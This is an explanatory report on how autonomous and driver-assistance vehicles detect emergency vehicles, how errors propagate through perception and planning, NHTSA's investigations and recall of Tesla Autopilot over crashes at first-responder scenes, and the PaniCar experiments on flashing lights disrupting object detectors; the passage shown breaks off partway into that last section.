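# When self-driving cars misread emergency vehicles: finding the fault across a fleet and fixing it

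## How a car recognises an emergency vehicle and where it can go wrong

Self-driving cars, and many cars that only assist a human driver, depend on a perception model, which is a set of neural networks that turn data from cameras, lidar (laser range-finding), radar and microphones into a list of nearby objects, each with a type, position and state. Police cars, ambulances and fire engines are hard for such a model to handle because they behave like other traffic much of the time, but not when they are active. An active emergency vehicle is one with its warning lights or siren on. It may run a red light or stand across a motorway lane, and other traffic must by law make room for it. An encounter is an occasion when a car comes close enough to an emergency vehicle to have to respond to it.

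A fleet encounters emergency vehicles routinely, even though any one car seldom does. *Capability spotlight* (Djuric and Yang, 2022), a post for the self-driving truck company Aurora, bases its estimate for Texas on about 10,000 emergency vehicles, a tenth of them out at any time, and 680,000 lane miles (a mile of four-lane road counts as four). Those figures give one emergency vehicle per 680 lane miles, not the one per 70 or so that the post reports. On a four-lane highway, that is one every 170 miles, well within a normal freight run.

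The cars in a fleet usually run the same perception model, so an error in the model affects all of them. But many bad encounters with emergency vehicles involve no perception error, and finding out whether one did requires tracing the data from the sensors to the brakes.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* divides the work of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, into perception, prediction and planning, in that order. Most accounts of self-driving software use the same division.

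According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies three-dimensional geometry, radar supplies velocity and works through rain, fog and dust, and cameras supply colour and text. The evidence that a light bar is flashing red and blue therefore comes almost entirely from the cameras. Microphones can add the siren, which they can pick up without a clear line of sight. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) describes an early effort, with the police and fire departments of Chandler, to improve detection. Wind noise at highway speed makes sirens harder to detect, a problem Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues (2022) raised in *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* when they chose to work from images alone.

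For each new frame of sensor data, the detector draws a box around each possible object and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then discards any object that scores below a detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a fire engine parked on the shoulder at night with its lights on is kept if it scores 0.92, but if it scores 0.45, later stages receive no information about it. Engineers cannot set the threshold very low, because the detector would then report objects that do not exist and the car would brake for them. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off and reports that flashing emergency lights can push a vehicle's score below the threshold.

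A tracker links the surviving detections from frame to frame, so that forty separate boxes become one vehicle with a path and a speed. A classifier then estimates the type of vehicle and whether its lights are on. For example, the system that Fan and colleagues built at Aurora crops a square around each tracked vehicle from the forward camera's image, scales it to 224 by 224 pixels, and feeds it to an image network that outputs the probability of an active emergency vehicle. It skips any vehicle less than 18 pixels wide in the image, which in effect sets a maximum range.

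The system can't rely on a single frame to tell whether an emergency vehicle is active, because flashing lights are dark part of the time. In the Aurora recordings, all the bulbs were dark in 8.2% of the frames of active vehicles. The system therefore keeps the last 25 outputs for each vehicle and reports an active emergency vehicle only when it has at least six frames and more than half of the stored outputs are positive. Collecting six frames delays the report by 0.6 seconds at an assumed rate of ten frames a second, and a truck at 65 mph travels about 17 metres in that time.

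The car then predicts how the objects around it will move. At Zoox, software draws the scene from above as an image of about 60 layers, and a network computes a range of likely paths for every moving object, up to about eight seconds ahead. It repeats the calculation every tenth of a second. The prediction depends heavily on a vehicle's type and the state of its lights, because a van approaching a red light will probably stop, while an ambulance with its siren on probably will not. In an example from Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017), the car stayed put after its light turned green because the perception model had labelled a vehicle coming from the right as an ambulance.

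Emergency vehicles also change how other traffic moves. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated seven kinds of encounter and ran existing detectors and predictors on them. Over a five-second forecast, the best learned predictor was off by 1.88 metres on average, compared with 1.44 metres for simply assuming that every vehicle would keep its present speed and direction. Prediction was worst where the emergency vehicle drove past a stop sign into crossing traffic. Detection was worst where cars moved aside to open a path. The detectors' average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.42 in those scenes and above 0.6 at red lights. The results suggest that detection and prediction are hardest in different scenes, but the evidence is weak. The models had no training on the simulator, detection and prediction were each tested on one recording per kind of encounter, and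 the sensors sat on the emergency vehicle itself. Every vehicle was also labelled "Car", so the benchmark does not test whether a detector recognises an ambulance as an ambulance.

Finally, the planner chooses a path and a speed. Djuric and Yang write that Aurora's system is meant to work out whether the emergency vehicle affects the truck's path, take any immediate action, and alert remote assistance, the staff who respond to a driverless vehicle's queries or guide it from a distance. The right action depends on the situation and on local law. Texas requires drivers passing a stationary active emergency vehicle to move over a lane or slow to 20 mph below the limit, and drivers behind a moving one to stay 500 feet back. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) lists the expected response as pulling to the right in the United States and to the left in Britain.

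Aurora's own videos, which naturally show successes, include two examples of good handling. In *Detecting and sharing the road with emergency vehicles*, the truck detects a stopped emergency vehicle in its lane from over 450 metres away, slows from 65 to 38 mph and steers around it. In *Making way for emergency vehicles*, several emergency vehicles come up behind on the shoulder, and the truck shifts to the left side of its lane to let them by.

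Newer systems merge some of these stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes. A slower vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) adds hints about unusual scenes. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path, which a separate layer checks. Tesla and the British company Wayve favour a single network for the whole task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Such a network still has to do the same work, but it is harder to see where an error occurred.

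### Four kinds of failure

For the parked fire engine with its lights on, an encounter can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What reaches the planner | What the car may do | Misclassification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is not detected | Nothing | Drive towards it at full speed | Yes |
| It is detected as an ordinary vehicle | A parked truck | Pass close by without slowing | Yes |
| Its lights are not read as active | A parked fire engine, not on a call | Pass close by without slowing | Yes |
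| It is read correctly but handled wrongly | An active fire engine | Stop in the crew's way, or pass too fast | No |

Misclassification is a perception error. If a car identifies a fire engine correctly and then blocks it, the fault is in prediction or planning, and more training on pictures of fire engines will not fix it. A car that misses a fire engine entirely may hit it, but one that mistakes it for a truck still detects an obstacle and will normally steer round it. In that case, the harm is more likely to come from passing the crew too fast or expecting a moving fire engine to stop at a red light.

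The model can also make the opposite error and mistake an ordinary vehicle for an active emergency vehicle. Fan and colleagues traced their difficult cases mostly to brake lights, the flashing lights of construction vehicles and reflections of the sun. Emergency vehicles made up only 3.4% of the vehicles in their data, or about one for every 28 others. At that ratio, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% on ordinary vehicles would produce as many false emergency vehicles as there are real ones. Engineers therefore have to limit how readily the classifier labels a vehicle as an active emergency vehicle.

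To tell whether perception or planning failed, an investigator needs to know which objects had been reported to the planner. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software in simulation, scores the planner against those reported objects, whether or not the reports were right. If the planned path runs through a fire engine, the error is in the planner if the fire engine was reported and in perception if it was not. Investigators can apply the same test to a real incident if the company releases the log of what the car had detected.

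Errors are easier to trace in a system with separate stages, and *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) lists this among the arguments that advocates make for modular designs. Understanding AI explains that Waymo's engineers can compare the perception component's output with the objects known to be in a scene. A single network that goes from pixels to steering may not produce a list of detected objects for engineers to inspect.

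Some failures involve both perception and planning. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a simulated crash of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported great uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner was not cautious enough in response, and the car accelerated into the one in front. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared planning systems that received different amounts of information about the perception model's uncertainty. The one that received more coped better with complex simulated traffic. For the fire engine, this would mean passing on "70% fire engine, 30% truck" instead of just "truck", which would give the planner a reason to slow down.

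### How small error rates add up

Each stage works on the output of the one before, so errors accumulate. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes how detection and tracking errors degrade later predictions. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors among the weaknesses of modular systems.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the system detects the emergency vehicle in 99% of encounters. Of those it detects, it gets the type right in 97%; of those, it reads the lights correctly in 95%; and of those, it handles 98% properly. The share of encounters that go right from start to finish is

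0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.894,

which leaves about 0.106, or roughly one encounter in nine, with a failure somewhere. In 1,000 encounters the system would miss 10 vehicles, give 30 the wrong type, misread the lights of 48 and mishandle 18. Perception accounts for 88 of the 106 failures. A perfect planner would therefore still leave 88, while raising the light-reading rate from 95% to 99% would cut the total to 68.

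Multiplying the four rates gives the exact success rate only because each rate is measured on the encounters that passed the previous stage. If an engineer measured each rate separately over all encounters, the success rate would depend on how much the failures overlap. A dark, wet night, for example, may cause several stages to fail at once. The success rate would be 0.95 if the failures overlapped completely, all falling within the worst 5% of encounters, and 0.89 if they did not overlap at all. A failed encounter seldom results in a crash, often because the emergency vehicle is in another lane.

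### One model in every car

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. A company trains one set of weights and copies it to every car of the same type. Every copy produces the same output from the same sensor data, so if the network gives an overturned ambulance a score of 0.3 in one city, it will give the same data that score in every city where the fleet drives.

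A software fault affects every car running that software, whereas a brake pad wears down with one car's mileage. A mechanic can find the worn pad by inspecting that car, and the next car probably has sound brakes. In a 2026 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls in the United States, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,791 driving systems covered had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) likewise ties a fault at Zoox to software installed on 105 robotaxis. The 100% figure means that every copy has the flaw, but not every encounter triggers it, because that also depends on the angle, the light and the dirt on the lens.

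*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that when many decision-makers rely on one model, errors that would have been idiosyncratic become systemic. Ten robotaxis running the same model might all misread the same fire engine, whereas ten human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Adding a second model only partly solves this. The paper cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

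A check on a model can also be weaker if it is built from the same model. Waymo derives its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that reviews its driving from one foundation model. It also runs a separate validation layer on the car, which tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. How well this layer protects against a missed fire engine depends on whether it has its own source of information about what is on the road, which Waymo does not make clear in its posts. One large advantage of the shared model is that a repair that works in one car works in all of them.

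### Who drives, and who owns the car

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* sorts vehicles by who is responsible for driving. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver remains fully responsible and must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis such as Waymo's, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and the people inside are passengers. The system that drives a robotaxi is usually called an automated driving system (ADS), although NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* applies the term from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 a driver must still be ready to take over. According to NHTSA, every car on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention.

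At Level 2, a perception error becomes a crash only if the driver also fails to correct it. If drivers caught nine in ten of the 106 failures in the invented example, about 11 would go uncorrected. A driver looking at a phone might catch none. Any account of a Level 2 crash has to cover both failures, and the driver's failure does not excuse the system's. In a robotaxi, nobody sits ready to brake, and remote staff may be too late to correct an error that lasts two seconds.

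Ownership matters most once the company knows about the fault. Level 2 cars belong to private owners, who may put off an update or dislike losing a feature. A robotaxi operator can update or park its own fleet without asking anyone. When Waymo recalled its cars over a fault in how they behaved around school buses, it noted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it owned every affected vehicle and that all of them already had the new software.

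### The remedies, and what a recall is

Retraining changes a model's weights using new or relabelled data, such as recordings of fire engines the model missed. It is suited to fixing misclassification, but it alters the whole model, so engineers must check that nothing else has become worse.

A software patch changes code, rules, thresholds or maps but leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would be a patch, as would adding a rule about how long to wait behind a stopped ambulance.

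An operating restriction is a remote change that forbids driverless operation in certain places, at certain times or in certain conditions. Freeways are an obvious boundary for such a restriction. A Waymo recall filed with NHTSA in 2026 drew a similar line, covering only the 3,871 systems capable of driverless freeway operation.

Remote disabling uses a command to the fleet to switch off a driving function or take whole vehicles out of service. This removes exposure to the fault without fixing it.

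A recall is the formal US process in which a maker reports a safety defect and remedies it, as federal law requires. The remedy for a software defect often arrives over the air, without the cars returning to a garage. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) is the agency's letter acknowledging a defect notice from Zoox. Because "recall" refers to the legal procedure rather than a type of repair, the term alone doesn't show whether the company retrained a model, edited a rule or kept its cars off certain roads.

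## Tesla Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles, 2018 to the present

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran into the back of a fire engine parked on a freeway in Culver City, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, a note by the law firm Babst Calland. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

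By August 2021 NHTSA had identified 11 crashes in which a Tesla with Autopilot or cruise control on hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. On 13 August the agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE21020) of an estimated 765,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists the crashes, from the first in Culver City to the latest in San Diego in July 2021. Most happened after dark, at scenes with markers such as flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board.

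Krisher (2021) reported in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* that, according to the government, Autopilot had trouble spotting parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA was more guarded in its own summary, where a perception fault was only one possibility. The agency planned to examine how the car monitors its driver, how it detects and responds to objects, and in what conditions Autopilot will operate.

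In an information request of 31 August, NHTSA (2021) added a twelfth crash, in Orlando, and told Tesla to explain how its cars detect an emergency scene. It asked about flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle to shield a crew, and about how low light affects detection. For each crash, it also asked whether any software meant to detect emergency vehicles had intervened. Public answers to those questions would have settled much of what is still in dispute.

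### The light-detection update of September 2021

Six weeks into the investigation, Tesla sent some cars an over-the-air update that NHTSA later called the Emergency Light Detection Update. With Autopilot on, an updated car was supposed to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and change its speed. In the owner's manual, as Electrek quotes it, Tesla wrote that Autopilot now "detects and slows down for emergency vehicles' lights at night". Based on that description, Tesla could have retrained a network, added a rule that acts on an existing network's output, or done both.

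Tesla did not file a recall. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to ask why, noting that a manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a safety defect must also file a recall notice. It asked for a history of the update, including any releases in "shadow mode", where new software runs in customers' cars without controlling them, and asked which incidents had prompted the update and which cars could not receive it. It also asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash.

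Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* that NHTSA clearly wanted a recall. Loveday (2021), in *NHTSA To Tesla*, wrote that Tesla could argue it had never promised its cars would stop for a stationary vehicle, because the manual already warned that they might not detect one. Tesla could then say that the update improved a product that had no defect. But this defence would let a maker avoid a recall for almost any hazard by describing it in the manual. NHTSA later rejected a similar argument about driver misuse.

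Tesla does not appear to have issued a recall for the update. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2024), an index of the follow-up investigation, lists two associated recalls. One, from February 2023, concerned how Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software behaved at intersections and responded to speed limits. The other was the Autopilot recall of December 2023, which did not concern detecting emergency lights. The index also lists 13 public documents, mostly letters and memos about confidentiality, but not Tesla's crash-by-crash assessment.

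There is little evidence on whether the update worked. CarExpert notes that one of the crashes NHTSA was investigating happened after the update, and the agency's list includes a crash in Desert Center, California, in January 2022. NHTSA did not say whether that car had the update or whether the scene was dark. Measuring the update's effect would require counts of both later crashes and the emergency scenes that updated cars passed safely.

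### Sixteen crashes and eleven sets of logs

On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002), a more serious stage of investigation. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the investigation now covered about 830,000 cars and 16 crashes. The agency had added six crashes to the original 11 and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. Not all 16 involved emergency vehicles. In Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, the Tesla hit a crash attenuator truck, a road-maintenance vehicle with a crushable barrier on the back.

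All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, which is about 230 metres of travel at 65 mph. The forward collision warning sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

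A collision warning can sound only if the car has detected an obstacle, so in most of these crashes the car did detect the vehicle ahead, but probably late. NHTSA did not publish when the detection happened in any of them. It also did not say whether the collision warning and Autopilot used the same detections, so Autopilot's planner may have registered the obstacle earlier than the warning system did, later, or not at all.

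The agency had detailed data for 11 of the crashes. In all 11, the car recorded the driver's hands on the wheel before impact, as the monitoring system required, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no prompt to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use.

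NHTSA wrote that misuse by a driver does not legally rule out a defect in the car, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. From then on, the investigation concentrated on how drivers supervised Autopilot.

### The analysis of 956 crashes

NHTSA then widened its review to all 956 crashes up to the end of August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators used the cars' own video, event data recorders and logs for the 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. For the 510 crashes in the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

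They set aside 489 crashes. In 165 another vehicle was at fault, in 131 they could not reach a finding, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully in use or had no bearing on the crash. Another 75 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, and 37 fell under "other". That left 467 crashes of three types:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
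- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, without meaning to or without noticing, and the car left its lane.

The 211 frontal crashes, which include those involving emergency vehicles, killed 14 people and injured 49. Of the 143 frontal crashes from the earlier period, 109 had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
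|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible to the driver for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54%. If it was visible for less than five seconds in all of the other 34, the share falls to 41%, and if it was visible for at least that long in all of them, the share rises to 65%. Even at the lowest figure, a large share of the drivers had time to brake or steer. But among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked in the last second, and 78% either did not steer or steered in the last second.

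NHTSA did not publish how many of the 211 frontal crashes involved emergency vehicles. The 16 crashes on its 2022 list provide a rough estimate for the earlier period. If all 16 are among that period's 143 frontal crashes, which their dates allow, they make up about 11% of them, or slightly less if the road-maintenance trucks are excluded. There is no count for the 68 frontal crashes of the later period. The two frontal crashes that NHTSA describes in detail involved a lorry turning across a highway in Virginia and a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

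The analysis also excludes every encounter that ended safely, including those in which the driver braked in time after the car failed to react. It therefore does not show how often Autopilot missed parked fire engines.

### Why NHTSA found the defect in driver engagement

When NHTSA opened the case in 2021, it said that detecting obstacles was mainly the driver's job, so a car's failure to detect a parked fire engine was a known limitation of driver assistance. The agency found evidence that drivers often had time to respond but did not.

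The crash types supported the same conclusion. Weak supervision could plausibly have contributed to all three types, but better recognition of fire engines would not have helped prevent the 256 crashes in which the car lost traction or the driver switched off Autosteer by accident.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested suspended lane centring and resumed it automatically. The agency thought that Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" invited them to trust the car too much. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA concluded that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged did not suit Autopilot's permissive operation.

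None of this ruled out a fault in the perception model. NHTSA wrote that the frontal crashes were often severe because a disengaged driver met a situation that exceeded Autopilot's abilities, such as obstacle detection or path planning. It did not say which of the two had failed in any group of crashes. The finding holds whether the car missed the fire engine or detected it and planned badly, which is probably one reason the agency could reach it without determining which had happened.

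### Recall 23V838

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between October and December 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had built with Autosteer for the US market. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as Autosteer controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

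With the defect defined in this way, the remedy had to change how the car supervises its driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out its five parts:

- An optional setting lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. Turning the wheel then cancels cruise control along with Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably and the driver can tell that Autopilot is off.
- The car applies stricter attention checks as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
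- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week, after three or five forced disengagements depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts are larger and higher on the screen.

All five are software patches, and none changes what the car detects, so a Tesla with the full remedy is no more likely to recognise a parked ambulance than before.

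Tesla distributed the remedy quickly by the standards of car repairs. Its first quarterly figures, for the start of 2024, showed that 1,821,966 cars had the remedy, about 90% of the total. By the end of 2025 the number had reached 2,007,492, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### The recall query, RQ24009

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal (45%), six involved lost grip (30%) and five involved an accidental switch-off (25%). The shares were almost the same in the 467 earlier crashes (45%, 31% and 24%), so there is no sign that the remedy dealt with one type better than the others. With only 20 crashes, the match may be chance, and the shares don't show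 whether crashes became rarer. NHTSA did not say whether any of the nine frontal crashes involved an emergency vehicle.

The agency also questioned the remedy's design. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the remedy over the air, and drivers could reverse it, even while driving. With the cabin camera covered, engineers at NHTSA's test centre found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it. It had also released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes without making them part of the recall, much as it had done with the light-detection update in 2021.

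Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" and that other makers would copy it unless NHTSA responded forcefully.

To measure the effect of the recall, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings. Those figures would allow a proper before-and-after comparison. Tesla first responded on 1 July 2024 and requested confidential treatment for the entire response. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that there is therefore no public version. In the latest known document from the file, an August 2024 memo, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla one more week to send some attachments. The agency had announced no outcome by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query, and the query still appears to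 be open.

### Tesla's safety figures and the telemetry gap

Tesla has consistently said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). Around the time of the recall, it also argued that Autopilot makes driving safer. For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, compared with one for every 1.4 million miles without it (EV inFocus).

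The comparison is flawed because Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where crashes per mile are rarer with or without Autopilot, while the miles without Autopilot include city streets. This difference in roads explains some of the gap between the two figures, and perhaps most of it.

NHTSA also pointed out that Tesla does not know about every crash, and it found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had not reported. The cars send crash reports over the mobile network, so Tesla receives them only if there is a signal and the antenna survives. Even with a connection, Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, meaning an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, only 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment. Tesla might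 learn of a somewhat larger share, because pretensioners can fire on their own, or a smaller one where the signal fails.

The gap means that nobody knows the true crash rate on Autopilot. It does not by itself explain the ratio between Tesla's two figures, since Tesla typically counts crashes this way both with and without Autopilot. Raw comparisons with other makers are also unreliable, and may make Tesla look worse. Most other makers had no such telemetry and waited for customers to file claims, so Tesla may have heard about a larger share of its crashes than they did. NHTSA says it therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes and not on counts alone.

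The gap is wider still for misclassification, because the telemetry that NHTSA describes picks up a perception error only if it leads to a violent collision. A Tesla that scrapes a police car's wing mirror may not set off an airbag, and if it fails to register an ambulance in the next lane but doesn't hit it, there is no crash to report.

### What the cars detected

The fullest public evidence about a Tesla's perception comes from one of the 16 crashes. On 27 February 2021, police had stopped a driver on a highway in Montgomery County, Texas, and a police vehicle stood in a traffic lane with its lights flashing. A 2019 Model X on Autopilot hit it at 54 mph, injuring five officers. The Wall Street Journal obtained the car's video and part of its data log, and its *Exclusive Tesla Footage Suggests Reasons for Autopilot Crashes* concluded that Autopilot had failed to recognise the stopped emergency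 vehicles.

According to Notebookcheck, the Tesla detected the first emergency vehicles, which were parked at the side of the road, but was late in detecting the one in its own lane. CarExpert puts that detection at 2.5 seconds and 34 metres before impact, although the car had detected moving traffic much further away. These figures are inconsistent, because a car at 54 mph covers about 60 metres in 2.5 seconds and needs only 1.4 seconds to cover 34. Either would be very late for detecting a vehicle with flashing lights on an open highway.

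The officers sued Tesla. They said the car was completely unable to detect at least four vehicles and six people, according to Baker City Herald's *Exclusive video raises new concerns about Tesla’s self-driving system*. The footage, if Notebookcheck describes it correctly, does not support so broad a claim. Tesla denied the allegations and blamed the driver, who was allegedly impaired. Autoblog (2023) reports that the car had issued 150 warnings in 34 minutes, about one every 14 seconds. That count supports Tesla's point about the driver, but also NHTSA's, because Autopilot remained available to a driver who had needed 150 warnings.

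Perception failed in this crash in that the planner seems to have received the obstacle far too late. A second failure may have followed. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from 54 mph in about 36 metres, so if the car had 2.5 seconds, prompt braking could have prevented the collision or greatly reduced its force. The impact speed of 54 mph suggests that the car braked little or had been travelling much faster, but the log is too incomplete to determine which.

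The public evidence supports a weaker conclusion about the other 15 crashes. NHTSA determined from video that the scenes were visible for eight seconds on average, so a camera facing the road had them in view, but the warnings came only just before impact. Something between the camera and the brakes failed for most of the approach, most likely because detection was late or missed. Poor planning could still explain any single case, and the detector outputs that would settle the question are not public.

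It is unclear whether the cars failed because these were emergency vehicles. Mistaking a fire engine for a truck would not explain a collision at highway speed, since the car would still have detected an obstacle. Tesla's manual warned about all stationary vehicles, and emergency vehicles may feature in these crashes mainly because they are among the few that regularly park in a live highway lane. Two crashes fit this explanation. In the Laguna Beach crash, which NHTSA dropped from its list, the Tesla hit a vehicle that had no lights on. In another, which The Wall Street Journal examined in 2024, a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned double trailer. An expert who studied the video and partial data suggested that the model had never been trained on images of one.

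A competing explanation is that flashing lights disrupt the detector at night. This would account for the number of crashes after dark, and Feldman, Shams and colleagues later tested it in the laboratory. The federal crash data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Doing so would require comparing how often Autopilot missed parked vehicles with and without flashing lights in similar darkness, and NHTSA has not published such a comparison.

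Outsiders have long depended on Tesla for evidence about Autopilot crashes. When the NTSB investigated another Autopilot crash in 2018, it needed Tesla's help to decode what the car had recorded (Fortune, 2018). In more recent federal reports on three fatal crashes between October 2025 and May 2026, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026). *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another redacted filing, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem a month later. Without the software version, the public cannot tell whether a car had a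 particular update when it crashed. NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla reports such crashes.

NHTSA publishes findings about perception when it investigates it. In March 2026 it upgraded an inquiry into Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and dust, covering 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) wrote that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver too late, and it "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Tesla told the agency that three of the nine crashes would not have happened with its newer software, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). In October 2021, NHTSA had asked Tesla for the same kind of estimate about the emergency-light update.

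## Flashing lights and falling detector confidence: the PaniCar experiments

Feldman, Shams and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University, UC Irvine and Fujitsu compared how well detectors that anyone can download recognise a vehicle with its emergency lights on and off. The 16 Tesla crashes on NHTSA's list prompted the work. *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) covered an early version, in which the team used five cameras and called the effect EpileptiCar. In the 2025 version, they used seven cameras and called it PaniCar. In both versions, they found that when a vehicle's emergency lights flash, the detector's confidence score for that vehicle swings up and down and sometimes falls below the detection threshold.

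### Seven cameras and four detectors

The team recorded video with a Tesla Model 3, a driver-assistance system from a company it calls "manufacturer C", and dashcams by HP, Pelsee, Azdome, Imagebon and Rexing. The dashcams came from Amazon and had some collision-detection features, but the team used them only as cameras, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a repost of a WIRED article on the early version. The researchers then ran the recordings through four open-source detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They did not use Tesla's own perception model.

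In the main test, each camera recorded a car for 60 seconds. The car's blue emergency lights stayed off for the first 30 seconds and flashed for the last 30, so each recording has its own baseline. The detectors gave the car a steady confidence score above 0.9 while the lights were off, but the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated when the lights were flashing and at times fell below 0.4.

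The same thing happened with footage from all seven cameras, although the size of the swings varied. In most recordings, the score was steadier before the lights came on.

### How a flash hides a car

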